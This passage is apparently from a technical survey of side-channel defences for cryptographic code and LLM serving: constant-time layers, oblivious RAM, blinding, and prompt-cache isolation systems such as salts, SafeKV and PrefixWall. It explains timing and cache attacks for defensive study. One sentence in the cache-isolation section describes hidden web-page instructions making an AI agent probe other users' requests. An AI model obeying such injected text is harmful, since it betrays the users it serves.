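Compilers can bring constant-time programs closer to this standard with speculative load hardening. The program keeps a flag m, which is 0 while it is on the right path. After each branch, it compares the branch condition with the path it is on, without branching again, and sets every bit of m to 1 if they disagree. Before using a value v as an address, it replaces v with v OR m. This leaves v unchanged on the right path but produces all ones on a wrong path, where the address therefore does not depend on v.

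Masking every value is slow and mostly unnecessary. *VellSSLH* (Priya, 2026) describes a compiler extension that masks only values that are public in normal execution, could become secret after a misprediction, and then affect something the attacker can observe. On X25519, a widely used method for agreeing on encryption keys, the protected code was 1.86% slower than unprotected code. Across 24 cryptographic routines, the protected code was on average 4% faster than code using the standard load hardening in LLVM, a common compiler, although the standard version was clearly faster on eight.

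Priya's tool comes with a machine-checked proof that the programs it accepts are speculatively constant-time, but the proof applies to the compiler's intermediate language, not the final machine code. *dfence* (2026) describes a different protection with the same kind of limitation. A compiler that runs out of registers moves values to memory and back, and these extra memory operations can break a guarantee that held for the source code.

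Load hardening alone also fails against Spectre variant 2, because the attacker can make the processor jump past the instructions that update the flag. *Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence, also known as SpecIBT, that solves this problem. It uses a feature of recent Intel processors that stops the program if an indirect call lands anywhere except on a specially marked instruction. Before each call, the program saves the intended destination in a register. The code at each marked destination then compares the saved address with its own. The two always match in normal execution, so a mismatch means the processor has mispredicted, and the program sets the flag. The defence checks function returns in a similar way.

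Baumann and colleagues proved that a program hardened in this way leaks no more with speculation than the original would leak without it, and the proof checker Rocq verified every step. The guarantee covers any program, constant-time or not. A constant-time program is therefore protected against the Spectre attacks that the proof covers, but a program that already leaks in normal execution will still leak.

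Nobody has yet implemented the defence in a real compiler, so its effect on running time is unknown. It extends the thorough form of load hardening, which adds about 150% to running time on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs. Baumann and colleagues expect the new checks to add little more. The proof also assumes that the processor stops speculating as soon as it reaches an unmarked destination. *Serberus* (2023) reports that several recent Intel designs can run up to two more instructions before stopping, including one memory read, and that the older Tiger Lake design can run seven.

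### Checking a language model against the rules

Neural networks seem well suited to constant-time code because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a vector by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million multiply-adds (each a multiplication followed by an addition). Ordinary code does them in the same order and reads the same memory addresses whatever values the vector and matrix contain.

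*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) examined each type of layer in a language model for branches and memory addresses that depend on the text. The attention, normalisation and fully connected layers had none. The main problem was the embedding lookup, where the address depends on the token. The audit did not cover the tokeniser, the lengths of the prompt and answer, differences in the speed of arithmetic, or models that choose among experts or stop early. The table includes these omitted cases too.

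| Part of the computation | What depends on the text | Way to remove the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenising | Branches and addresses | Hide which entries the tokeniser reads |
| Embedding lookup | Address | Read the whole table, or hide the position |
| Multiplication by zero | Duration, on some hardware | Turn off zero-skipping |
| Arithmetic on very small numbers | Duration, on some hardware | Treat these numbers as zero |
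| Expert routing | Branches and addresses | Run every expert |
| Early exit | Number of layers | Run every layer |
| Choosing the most likely token | Branches, in simple code | Use conditional moves |
| Prompt length, answer length and stopping | Number of steps | Pad to a fixed length |

Some of these changes have only small drawbacks. Umar and colleagues rewrote the search for the most likely token with conditional moves, which added less than 0.4% to the time for an answer. Simple code for ReLU uses a branch, but the vector instructions in server processors can compute it without one. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) develops constant-time versions of such functions for small devices. Many processors also have a setting that treats very small numbers as zero, which removes the slowdown they cause and rarely affects a model's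 answers.

Skipping zeros is a more serious problem because it makes the running time of even dense matrix multiplication depend on the data, as in the attack by Asher and colleagues. In their tests, an AMX operation used about 12 nanojoules on inputs of all zeros and 15 on all ones, even with the processor's frequency fixed. They estimate that turning off zero-skipping would use up to 25% more energy per operation and double the running time. They recommend instead holding every response until the slowest case would have finished, which added 7.24% on average for their small classifiers. Dense multiplication is constant-time only on hardware that takes no shortcuts for particular values, and a customer who rents an accelerator may be unable to check this.

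Expert routing, early exit and speculative decoding are harder to fix because they save computation by doing less work on some inputs. Running all 64 routed experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, instead of 6, would multiply the routed-expert computation by almost 11.

Operators of early-exit models can add dummy instructions so that the short and long routes take the same time. The dummy instructions would have to use AMX too to stop the attack by Kalyanapu and colleagues. The researchers think it is more practical to power AMX off each time the core switches to another program, which increases power consumption by 2% to 12%.

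### Hiding the embedding lookup

A server can hide which row of the embedding table it needs by multiplying the whole table by a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a 1 at the token's position), the step that the lookup normally replaces. Take a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama 3.1, and vectors of 4,096 numbers:

128,000 × 4,096 ≈ 524 million multiply-adds

A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiply-adds per token, one for each parameter, so the full multiplication adds about 7%. The multiplication also has to read the whole table, which is about 1 GB at two bytes per number, compared with 16 GB for all the model's weights. One reading can serve every request in a batch. The software must not skip the rows that it multiplies by zero, because that would turn the multiplication back into a lookup.

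Umar and colleagues timed several alternatives on GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, running on a server CPU inside an SGX enclave. The last column gives the total time for a 256-token prompt and a 128-token answer, calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Processing the prompt | Each further token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, which leaks | 184 ms | 37.2 ms | 4.9 s |
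| Reading the whole table | 535 ms | 57.1 ms | 7.8 s |
| Oblivious RAM | 251 ms | 38.6 ms | 5.2 s |
| Computing the vector | 190 ms | 38.9 ms | 5.1 s |

Reading the whole table made the answer 59% slower. An estimate based on this model's multiply-add count would have been about 14%, so the count can be a poor predictor of the actual slowdown. The software went through the table separately for each token, copying out the right row with vector instructions rather than using matrix multiplication, so a 256-token prompt required 256 passes. Matrix multiplication can use each part of the table for all the tokens at once, which should bring the slowdown closer to the estimate.

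Oblivious RAM added only 5%. This technique hides which item a program accesses by making extra reads and writes and moving the data around. *TENNOR* (2026) explains that an observer who sees every address learns only how many accesses there were. Circuit ORAM, the version that performed best here, stores the table's rows in a tree. Each access reads a path from the root to a leaf, then assigns the row it found to a new random leaf, so a second request for the same row normally follows a different path.

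The method in the last row of the table replaces the embedding table with a small neural network. Hash functions turn the token's number into 2,048 values, and the network computes the vector from them, with the same steps for every token. This also added about 5%, but Umar and colleagues had to train the whole model further to make it work. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.6 to 15.0. Oblivious RAM is the easier choice unless prompts are long or batches large, because an operator can add it to an existing model without changing the model's answers.

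The overhead is this small only because a language model does so much other computation. Umar and colleagues also tested models that recommend products or advertisements, which do little except look up rows in tables with up to ten million entries. Their fastest protected versions took 7.5 and 8.8 times as long as ordinary lookups.

### Hiding the tokeniser's lookups

Umar and colleagues assumed that users tokenise their prompts on their own devices. If the server does it, as is usual, the tokeniser leaks the text before it reaches the model. Common tokenisers start from single characters and repeatedly join neighbouring pieces, looking up each possible pair in a table. Hornetz and colleagues used these lookups to recover prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. They considered oblivious RAM as a defence but found that it made the lookups 53 to 369 times slower.

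*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this overhead considerably. Its own implementation of Circuit ORAM still made the tokeniser 19 times slower and tripled the time to first token (TTFT) on average. Moving the tokeniser to the GPU made it 632 times slower, because each join depends on the one before it.

OTRO uses an older and simpler form of oblivious RAM that stores the table in a secret random order. Each lookup reads one position in the table. The program keeps the entries it has already used in a small separate store and reads through this store on every lookup. If the entry is there, the program reads an unused dummy position in the table instead, so it never reads the same position twice in one ordering. After a set number of lookups, it has to shuffle the whole table again, which is slow. But the tokeniser never changes its tables, so OTRO can keep many copies, each in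 a different order, and shuffle the used ones in the background. It also splits long prompts into chunks and tokenises the next chunk while the GPU processes the current one.

On three of the four models tested, OTRO roughly doubled the TTFT for prompts of 2,000 words, where the wait was only about a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words, it was 2% to 4% faster than the ordinary tokeniser. This comparison favours OTRO, because its work overlapped with the GPU's, while the ordinary tokeniser had to finish the whole prompt before the GPU could start. Without this overlap, OTRO's TTFT at that length was 24% to 71% higher than the ordinary tokeniser's. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processes prompts faster than the shuffling could run, so its TTFT with OTRO remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as with the ordinary tokeniser, even for long prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the copies also took about 1.6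 GB of extra memory.

OTRO hides memory addresses, which is a weaker guarantee than constant time. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that time individual instructions, and one comparison in their code still uses a branch that depends on the text. They point out that a conditional move would remove the branch.

### Hiding the length

Neither project tries to hide prompt length, which can reveal a lot. Lee and colleagues calculated how well an observer could identify one of 20,000 real prompts from its exact length in bytes. On average, the length left as much uncertainty as a choice among 47 equally likely prompts. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, it left about as much as a choice between two. A real observer would rarely have a complete list of possible prompts, so these figures are close to a worst case. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping prompts into broad length classes.

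An observer could also learn more from the number of table lookups than from the length alone. Knowing both narrowed the prompt to about three possibilities. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups until the total reaches the next multiple of a fixed number, which removes nearly all of this extra information.

Hiding the length of answers takes much more computation than hiding the embedding lookup. Suppose a service allows answers of up to 4,000 tokens and the average answer has 400. To make every answer look equally long to a spy program on the same machine, the model would have to keep generating tokens after the real answer ended, until it reached 4,000. This would add 900% to the decode work on average, whereas multiplying the whole embedding table adds about 7%.

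Rounding each answer up to the next multiple of 100 tokens would add about 50 tokens on average, or 12.5%, and leave 40 possible lengths that an observer could distinguish. Empty messages can replace the extra tokens when the observer is watching the network.

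## Randomising inputs before they are processed

In blinding, the program combines its input with a random number that the attacker does not know, computes on the combination, and then removes the random number's effect from the result. Constant-time code goes through the same steps for every secret, whereas the running time of blinded code can vary, but the variation depends on the random number.

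### Blinding in RSA

An RSA key has two public numbers, n and e, and a secret exponent d. Raising a number r to the power e and then to the power d gives back r, if the computer keeps only the remainder after division by n:

(r^e)^d = r mod n

To decrypt a message c, a server computes c^d mod n. In the timing attack on RSA that Kocher published in 1996, the attacker knows c, so they can simulate the first steps of this computation and predict how long each should take. In the same paper, Kocher proposed a defence called blinding, in which the server randomises c before decrypting it.

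1. The server picks a random r and computes c × r^e mod n.
2. It raises the result to the power d. This gives c^d × r^(ed), which equals c^d × r mod n.
3. It divides by r, which leaves c^d.

With n = 55, e = 3, d = 27 and c = 17, a server without blinding computes 17^27 mod 55 = 8. With blinding, if the server picks r = 2, it first multiplies 17 by 2³ = 8 and gets 136, or 26 mod 55. It then computes 26^27 mod 55 = 16 and divides by 2 to get 8. If it picks r = 3, it computes 19^27 mod 55 = 24 instead, and 24 / 3 is again 8. An attacker who knows that c is 17 does not know whether the server was working on 26, 19 or some other number, so they cannot predict a time to compare with the measured one.

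The server needs a new r each time, because an attacker might learn a reused one through timing. Generating a fresh pair of r and r^e for every message is slow, so Kocher suggests squaring both numbers to get the next pair. In the example, the pair 2 and 8 becomes 4 and 9 (64 mod 55), which is still valid because 4³ mod 55 is 9. Updating and using the pair takes four multiplications, compared with about 352 in the exponentiation that Kocher timed.

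Blinding c does not hide the average running time, which can reveal how many 1 bits d contains. A server can prevent this by also adding a random multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to d, where p and q are the prime factors of n. For n = 5 × 11, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40, so the exponents 27, 67 and 107 all give the same answer, but they contain four, three and five 1 bits. *RSA Implementation Guidance* (2023), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, recommends both kinds of blinding in addition to constant-time code.

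Step 3 can leak even when the first two steps do not, because its result is the real message instead of a random value. In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) found such a leak in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL's arithmetic code dropped leading zeros, so a message that began with many zeros took slightly less time to process. The difference was under 30 nanoseconds, but 10,000 timings of each kind of message were enough to detect it on a carefully tuned machine. An attacker who can learn this about many related messages can eventually decrypt one without the key. OpenSSL fixed the leak in February 2023. Kario (2025) explains that earlier analyses missed it because they checked the exponentiation, which was constant-time, and not the code that removed the mask.

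### Masking one layer of a neural network

Blinding works in RSA because exponentiation turns a factor of r^e in the input into a factor of r in the output, which is easy to remove. Matrix multiplication has a similar property for addition. If W is a layer's weights, x its input and r a random mask, then

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

With a weight of 3, an input of −2 and a mask of 5, the masked input is −2 + 5 = 3. Multiplying it by the weight and then subtracting the weight times the mask gives 3 × 3 − 3 × 5 = −6, the same as 3 × (−2).

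Subtracting the mask's contribution does not always work for the activation function that follows. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(−2) = 0, but with the same mask of 5, subtraction gives ReLU(−2 + 5) − ReLU(5) = 3 − 5 = −2. For an input of 2, subtraction gives the right answer, 7 − 5 = 2. The correction therefore depends on whether the input is negative, which the mask is supposed to hide.

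If the program instead multiplies by a random positive number, it can still remove the mask after ReLU, since ReLU(r × x) = r × ReLU(x). However, every zero remains a zero, and the number of zeros affects the running time in the attack by Asher and colleagues. Multiplication also does not work with the smoother functions that many language models use. A program that masks its linear layers must therefore remove the mask before each activation and apply a new one afterwards, and it needs somewhere safe to do so.

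### Slalom and its successors

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses an SGX enclave on the CPU as its trusted environment. The enclave sends the linear layers to a faster but untrusted GPU.

1. Before any input arrives, the enclave generates a random r for each linear layer and computes Wr.
2. It sends x + r to the GPU, which returns W(x + r).
3. It subtracts Wr, applies the activation function, and masks the result with the next layer's r.

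All the masked arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime just below 2^24, so x + r is equally likely to have any value, whatever x is. With ordinary decimals, an unusually large x + r would suggest a large x. The enclave still computes the activations, which make up about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16. Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as the enclave alone, not counting the time to prepare the masks. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave.

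Slalom hides the user's data from whoever controls the GPU, but it was not designed to prevent timing attacks. It should prevent attacks that rely on the GPU skipping zeros, because the zeros in x + r are at random positions. But the enclave still handles the real values, and Slalom's security proof assumes that the enclave leaks nothing.

Later researchers tried to extend the method to language models, where rounding affects the output more. Rounding numbers to integers lowered the accuracy of Slalom's image classifiers by less than half a percentage point. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) applied the same masking to Llama 3.2 3B, and none of 100 answers was identical to the original model's. One changed token can alter all the text after it. The answers were still close in meaning, with an average similarity of 93%.

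Batan Arachchige and colleagues' system keeps ordinary decimals and adds random noise of limited size. At one setting, 84 of 100 answers were identical to the original. The system was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, but still about eight times slower than an unprotected GPU. The noise gives weaker secrecy than Slalom's masks. The formal guarantee covers only a single masked operation, while a real prompt goes through many, and covering them all would take an overwhelming amount of noise. The evidence for the whole system is therefore experimental. An attack model reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy from unmasked data, but did little better than guessing once the noise was added. The researchers leave side channels out of scope.

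Fresh masks are also slow to use, because computing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured the delay on Llama 3 8B, in a design meant to protect a company's model on a customer's machine. The first token took 187 seconds when the enclave computed each mask's effect as needed, and 3.6 seconds when it mixed each mask from a small stored set.

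Mixing stored masks is a quick way to refresh them, like Kocher's squaring, but an attacker can remove the resulting masks by solving linear equations. If the enclave stores ten masks, every mixture of them lies in the same ten-dimensional space, although the masked vectors have 14,336 dimensions. The attacker collects slightly more than ten masked versions of an all-zero input, which contain only the mask, works out the space from them, and filters it out of everything else the enclave sends. The attack recovered one layer's secrets in about six minutes.

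An enclave could instead prepare a large supply of masks and use each once. For just one matrix in each of the model's 32 layers, the masks and their effects take up about 2.4 MB per token, or 2.4 GB for 1,000 tokens.

Other designs shuffle or rescale a model's weights, again to protect the model rather than the user's prompt. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks one of these designs, ArrowCloak, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a systematic attack on the wider group. *Amulet* (2025) also disguises the activations and gives mathematical proofs of secrecy.

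### Other defences that use randomness

Several unrelated defences are also known as randomisation. They differ in what they hide and from whom.

| Defence | What it hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | The values in a computation | Someone timing it, or the owner of an untrusted chip |
| Noise against adversarial examples | The exact input the model will process | The person who supplied the input |
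| Random tokens in a prompt | Whether the prompt matches another one in the cache | Other customers |
| Randomised cache placement | Which memory addresses compete for space | Other programs on the machine |

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels. Adding small random changes to the input can disrupt the attacker's alterations. The model never removes this noise, so it must be small enough to leave the right answer unchanged. A medical record altered this slightly is still recognisably the same record, and the noise therefore does little to stop an observer from learning about it through timing.

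Randomised caches are a hardware defence against Prime+Probe. In an ordinary CPU cache, the address predictably determines the set, so an attacker can easily find addresses that compete with the victim's. A randomised cache uses a secret key to choose the location. Such caches have proved hard to get right. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) describes how attackers found a quick way to identify competing addresses in one design, ScatterCache. A later design, Mirage (unrelated to Yan and Zhang's prompt-cache defence of the same name), makes room by evicting a random line from anywhere in the cache.

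An attacker can still measure how much of the cache other programs use in total, and Mirage's designers do not claim to prevent this. *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) disputes a reported theft of encryption keys through this channel, but *Addendum* (2025) maintains that the leak remains after the proposed corrections to the experiment.

Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built four of these designs into a working processor. The first versions lowered its clock speed by 1% to 35%. After they redesigned the three slowest, the clock speed with each was at most 10% below that of the ordinary processor, though cache accesses took longer or fewer could overlap. These designs are for the large cache that all cores share, so they would not stop Weiss and colleagues' attack on detokenising, which uses the level 1 cache. Random placement alone would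 not stop Flush+Reload either, because a shared line is fast to read wherever it is in the cache.

### Random tokens at the start of a prompt

A match in a shared prompt cache must start at the first token, so a user can prevent matches by starting each prompt with a few random tokens. Wu and colleagues suggested rare tokens as a defence against their attack, PROMPTPEEK, but did not test them.

The tokens have to be secret as well as rare. If every user's prompt starts with the same unusual symbol, an attacker can add it too, and the prompts match again. Four tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 have about 2.7 × 10^20 possible values. But if the server matches one token at a time, as SGLang does, an attacker can find them one by one in at most 4 × 128,000 = 512,000 guesses, though the server may evict the victim's prompt from its cache long before the attacker finishes. If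 the server matches only large blocks or whole messages, the attacker has to guess all four tokens together.

The position of the random tokens determines how much of the saving is lost. If they come at the very start, users cannot share anything, including a long system prompt. If an application puts them after a public system prompt and before the user's text, everyone can still share the system prompt, and only the private part cannot be matched. This placement does not protect a secret system prompt, which has to come after the random tokens.

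If the system chooses new tokens for every request, it also cannot reuse its processing of a user's own earlier prompts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, reprocessing a 10,000-token chat would add about 4.5 seconds to every reply. Keeping the same secret tokens for one user or one conversation avoids this delay.

Unlike the effect of a mask in RSA, the effect of the random tokens cannot be removed afterwards, because the model reads them as part of the prompt. The tokens may change the wording of an answer or lead the model to comment on them. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The tokens may also fail to prevent a match in a semantic cache, since a few meaningless symbols might not change the prompt's overall meaning enough. A cache salt separates users' entries without changing what the model reads.

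### Which parts of a server can use blinding

A model server can blind the RSA operations that prove its identity to users, and standard encryption libraries do this. Blinding protects the key from timing attacks on those operations, but not from a transient-execution attack that reads the key from memory.

Masking also works for linear layers, but it makes most sense when a trusted processor sends work to an untrusted one. A single chip doing everything has to compute both W(x + r) and Wr, which doubles the work unless it computed Wr earlier. Masking hides only the timing differences caused by the values being multiplied, and only some hardware has such differences.

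The matrix multiplication that can hide the embedding lookup is also linear, so a server could mask the one-hot input vector. The hardware would then have no predictable zeros to skip, but masking adds little protection on hardware that does not skip zeros.

Blinding cannot hide decisions that the server has to act on. A tokeniser must find the real pieces of text, a router must send each token to the right experts, and an early-exit model must stop when its real confidence is high enough. Masking the inputs to these steps does not help if an observer can see the server act on the result. Masking also does not hide the length of an answer, because a masked answer of 400 tokens still takes 400 steps.

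A prompt cache cannot use a new random value for each request, because identical inputs would no longer match. The server can keep some of the benefit of caching only if the random value stays the same for all users who are allowed to share cached entries.

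## Separating one user's prompt cache from another's

An operator can protect a shared prompt cache by delaying replies that hit the cache until they take as long as replies that miss it. The operator can also keep a separate cache for each user or group, so that a prompt never matches one cached for another user or group. An attacker's correct guess about someone else's prompt then takes as long as a wrong one, and more precise timing doesn't help. The drawback of separate caches is that the server has to process the same text again for each user or group.

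### Cache salts

vLLM separates users with a cache salt, a value that it mixes into the key under which it stores a prompt. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, each block's key is a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. The first block has no predecessor, and the salt goes in there. For a prompt with blocks B₀, B₁ and B₂, the keys are:

h₀ = H(salt, B₀)

h₁ = H(h₀, B₁)

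h₂ = H(h₁, B₂)

Suppose Alice and Bob send the same prompt with different salts. Their first hashes differ because the salts do, and each later hash differs because it includes the one before it. When Bob's prompt arrives, the server looks up his h₀, finds nothing, and processes the whole prompt.

In theory, two different inputs could have the same hash, which is called a collision. But vLLM's default hash function, SHA-256, has 2^256 possible outputs, so even among a trillion cached blocks the chance of any collision is below 1 in 10^53. vLLM also offers a faster hash function without cryptographic guarantees, and according to its documentation, a collision could leak private information.

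A developer with the username dr75 proposed the feature in April 2025, in *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*. When a reviewer asked why the salt went only into the first block, dr75 (2025) replied that the chain of hashes already carries it to the others. The salt is not part of the model's input, so it cannot affect the answer.

Salts are optional in vLLM, and all requests without one share a cache. Installing a version that supports salts therefore gives no protection unless the operator uses them. chang-l (2025) proposed the same feature for Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine, with a check that rejects empty salts.

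Salts do not work for semantic caches, which look for similar meanings rather than equal hashes. Addagada (2026) points out in *Governing the KV Cache* that the operator has to give each user a separate search index instead.

### A label that sometimes has to be secret

*Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares a salt to an invisible first word on every prompt. The salt labels a partition of the cache and does not randomise any timing, so a user's repeated prompt is still faster than a new one. Numbering the users 1, 2, 3 and so on would separate their caches just as well as random salts, as long as nobody could use another person's number.

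When clients choose their own salts, the salts need to be random because each one also serves as a password. If an application used email addresses as salts, an attacker who could set the salt would only need the victim's address to probe the victim's cache. The proposal by dr75 therefore uses random 256-bit salts. In Addagada's design, the server computes the salt from a secret key and the user's verified identity, so the client doesn't have to choose it.

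Even a random salt does not protect users from others who share it. If a whole organisation has one salt, any member can probe the others' prompts, and the operator may be able to as well. Verma and Servan-Schreiber's company, Tinfoil, runs models in enclaves so that its own staff cannot read customers' prompts. But if Tinfoil knew a customer's salt, it could send guesses with that salt and time the replies. Its software therefore creates a secret on the customer's device and encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it. Customers who do not supply a secret get a salt based on their API key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil.

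### How many users should share a cache

Sharing a cache across a wider group saves more computation but lets more people spy on each other. For example, an application might have a 2,000-token system prompt and 1,000 users, who belong to 20 organisations and send ten requests each. The table shows how often the server has to process the system prompt if entries stay in the cache. The times use Song and colleagues' estimate of 0.45 milliseconds per token for a model with 70 billion parameters.

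| Who shares a cache | Who can still probe whom | Prefills of the system prompt | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any user can probe any other | 1 | 0.9 seconds |
| Each organisation | Members can probe each other | 20 | 18 seconds |
| Each user | Only someone, or some program, using the same account | 1,000 | 15 minutes |
| Nobody (each request is separate) | Nobody | 10,000 | 2.5 hours |

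Each copy of an entry is less likely to stay in the cache when there are many copies. In Llama 3 70B, the keys and values of one token take about 0.33 MB. One copy of the system prompt takes 0.66 GB, but 1,000 copies take about 655 GB, more than the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs. The server would have to evict some copies and compute them again.

How much a service loses by separating its users' caches depends on whether users mostly repeat themselves or each other. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured this on public collections of prompts. In a collection of long chats, the reuse rate was 31% within users and 9% between them, so separate caches would keep most of the benefit. In a collection of unrelated tasks, it was 0% within users and 63% between them, so separate caches would lose all of it.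 In their tests, separating users increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% on Llama 2 13B and by 8% to 39% on Llama 2 70B.

Throughput falls less when larger groups each have their own cache. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, found that a fully loaded cluster with a separate cache for each account still had 94.5% of the throughput it had with a single shared cache.

However, Sun and Xiao argue that even a single account is too large a group to share a cache. An AI agent sends requests that nobody reviews, and hidden instructions on a web page could make it probe other requests from the same account. Resellers put many customers behind one account, and anyone who steals a key can probe its owner's prompts. They would therefore separate every request by default and let related requests opt into a shared group.

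A separate salt for each conversation would be a compromise that lets a chat reuse its own history. Verma and Servan-Schreiber decided against it for Tinfoil because a coding agent would have to reprocess the user's standing instructions in every new session.

### Sharing only the public part

dr75 also proposed setting the salt separately for each message, so that the 1,000 users in the example could share the cached system prompt and keep only their own text separate. The system prompt would have no salt, a company document would have the organisation's salt, and the user's question would have a personal one. Each salt would protect its own message and everything after it. vLLM first adopted a simpler design with one salt per request, which does not allow this partial sharing.

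Putting random tokens directly after the system prompt has a similar effect. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends using a hard-to-guess user or session identifier there.

Addagada estimates that salting only the private part keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing when 2,000 tokens are common to all users and 119 are private. Addagada extrapolated this from measurements on Qwen2.5 7B, which took 149.6 milliseconds to produce the first token for a prompt of that length without the cache and 32.8 with it. With only the private part left to process, the wait would be about 41 milliseconds.

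Addagada argues that sharing the common part reveals nothing, because every user's request produces the same hit there. This is reasonable for the system prompt of a busy application. Sun and Xiao object that a hit on a public text still reveals that somebody used it, and when. That could matter a great deal to lawyers studying a rarely read court judgment, for example.

### SafeKV

SafeKV, a system that Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, automatically checks text for private information to decide what is safe to share.

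1. The server marks each new cache entry as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it.
2. In the background, a program checks the text for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. A small language model then looks for private details that follow no fixed pattern. If it is unsure, the main model decides, using the recent conversation as context. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this last check.
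3. If the checks find nothing private, the server lets all users reuse the entry.
4. The server continues to monitor who uses the entry, and makes it private again if the pattern suggests probing.

Chu and colleagues tested this against an attacker who could open several accounts, send repeated guesses and compare the timings statistically. The targets were prompts containing 54 kinds of personal data. In more than 94% of the periods tested, on average, the attacker could not tell cache hits from misses.

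SafeKV recovered much of the speed that full separation loses. In long chats with DeepSeek-R1, full separation made the time to first token 118% longer than with full sharing, while SafeKV made it 34% longer. Across the tests, SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of full separation. But when all users had the same system prompt of about 8,000 tokens, SafeKV was slightly slower than sharing only that prompt.

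### PrefixWall

*PrefixWall* (Pennas and Guarnieri, 2026) describes a system that relies only on who reuses the text, not on what the text means. A later version of the paper calls the system CacheSolidarity.

1. The server records which user created each cache entry.
2. When another user's prompt matches the beginning of a cached prompt, the server allows the reuse and flags the last entry that the two have in common.
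3. After a flagged entry, users can reuse only entries they created themselves. The server processes the rest of their prompt from scratch.

Suppose Alice fills in a common template with her name and diagnosis. An attacker sends the same template and name with the wrong diagnosis. The server reuses everything up to the diagnosis and flags that point. Even if the attacker's next guess is right, the server does not reuse Alice's entries past the flag, so the reply is as slow as for a wrong guess. The attacker therefore gets only one guess, even with multiple accounts.

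Pennas and Guarnieri proved that an attacker learns nothing about other users' entries from cache hits and misses unless the secret is in the first entry, which has no earlier entry for the server to flag, or the attacker's first guess is correct. They simulated attacks on four collections of real prompts and found secrets in the first entry of 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts. The attacker guessed the secret on the first attempt in 3.24% of prompts on average.

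The speed tests had ten users, one of whom was an attacker trying different values in a known template. Compared with full separation, PrefixWall increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%. On average across the workloads, it stayed within 5% to 10% of full sharing. It had no advantage when users repeated only their own prompts, because full separation loses no cache reuse in that case.

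### Mistakes and attackers who adapt

If SafeKV misses a secret and shares its cache entry, an attacker can detect the secret as easily as on an unprotected server. When Pennas and Guarnieri tested their own reconstruction of SafeKV, it missed remarks such as "I pick up insulin weekly" and an email address written out in words. Chu and colleagues found that the small language model's accuracy fell to about 50% on longer prompts whose meaning depended on context. DeepSeek-R1 got over 90% of these right, but SafeKV uses the larger model only when the smaller one's confidence is low, so the larger model would not catch mistakes the smaller one made with high confidence.

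Chu and colleagues reply that entries start out private and that the server can withdraw permission to share them. In their test, the attacker could do no better than guess after the server did so. Withdrawing permission limits how long a secret is exposed, but it may come too late if the attacker needs only one cache hit.

PrefixWall has the same problem when an attacker has an exact copy of a document and wants to know whether anyone has uploaded it. If the document comes after instructions that other users have already shared, the flag at the end of the instructions stops the attack, but if it comes first in the prompt, the attacker's single guess succeeds.

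The opposite mistake leaks nothing but wastes computation. Suppose the first two users of a PrefixWall server use different applications whose system prompts start with the same few sentences. The server flags the end of those sentences, and later users of either application can no longer share the rest of its system prompt. Pennas and Guarnieri accept such errors because the overall loss was small in their tests. According to the SafeKV paper, its checks never delay an answer, so a slow check only delays sharing.

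Attackers may also change their behaviour to avoid detection. SafeKV monitors the ratio of distinct users to hits for each cache entry, but Chu and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of which ratios are suspicious. In one part of the paper, a low ratio is suspicious because an attacker produces many hits from few accounts. An attacker who makes 100 hits from two accounts has a ratio of 0.02, but one who uses 100 accounts for one hit each has a ratio of 1, like a popular prompt. In another part, a high ratio is suspicious if only one user had used the entry before. This rule could catch the attacker with 100 accounts, but it could also stop users from sharing the cache entry for a harmless prompt that has just become popular. Chu and colleagues advise operators to adjust the threshold to their own traffic.

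PrefixWall has an optional setting that turns off its restrictions when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. An attacker could try to trigger this by flooding the server with requests. Pennas and Guarnieri reply that PrefixWall reacts only to sustained changes and continues to flag entries while the restrictions are off. An operator can also leave the restrictions on permanently, as Pennas and Guarnieri did in their main tests.

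In Pennas and Guarnieri's comparison, PrefixWall protected 96.12% of prompts and a reconstruction of SafeKV protected 96.95%. The difference is too small to favour either system, especially as SafeKV's original code was not public. Pennas and Guarnieri conclude that operators who need absolute security should separate users completely.

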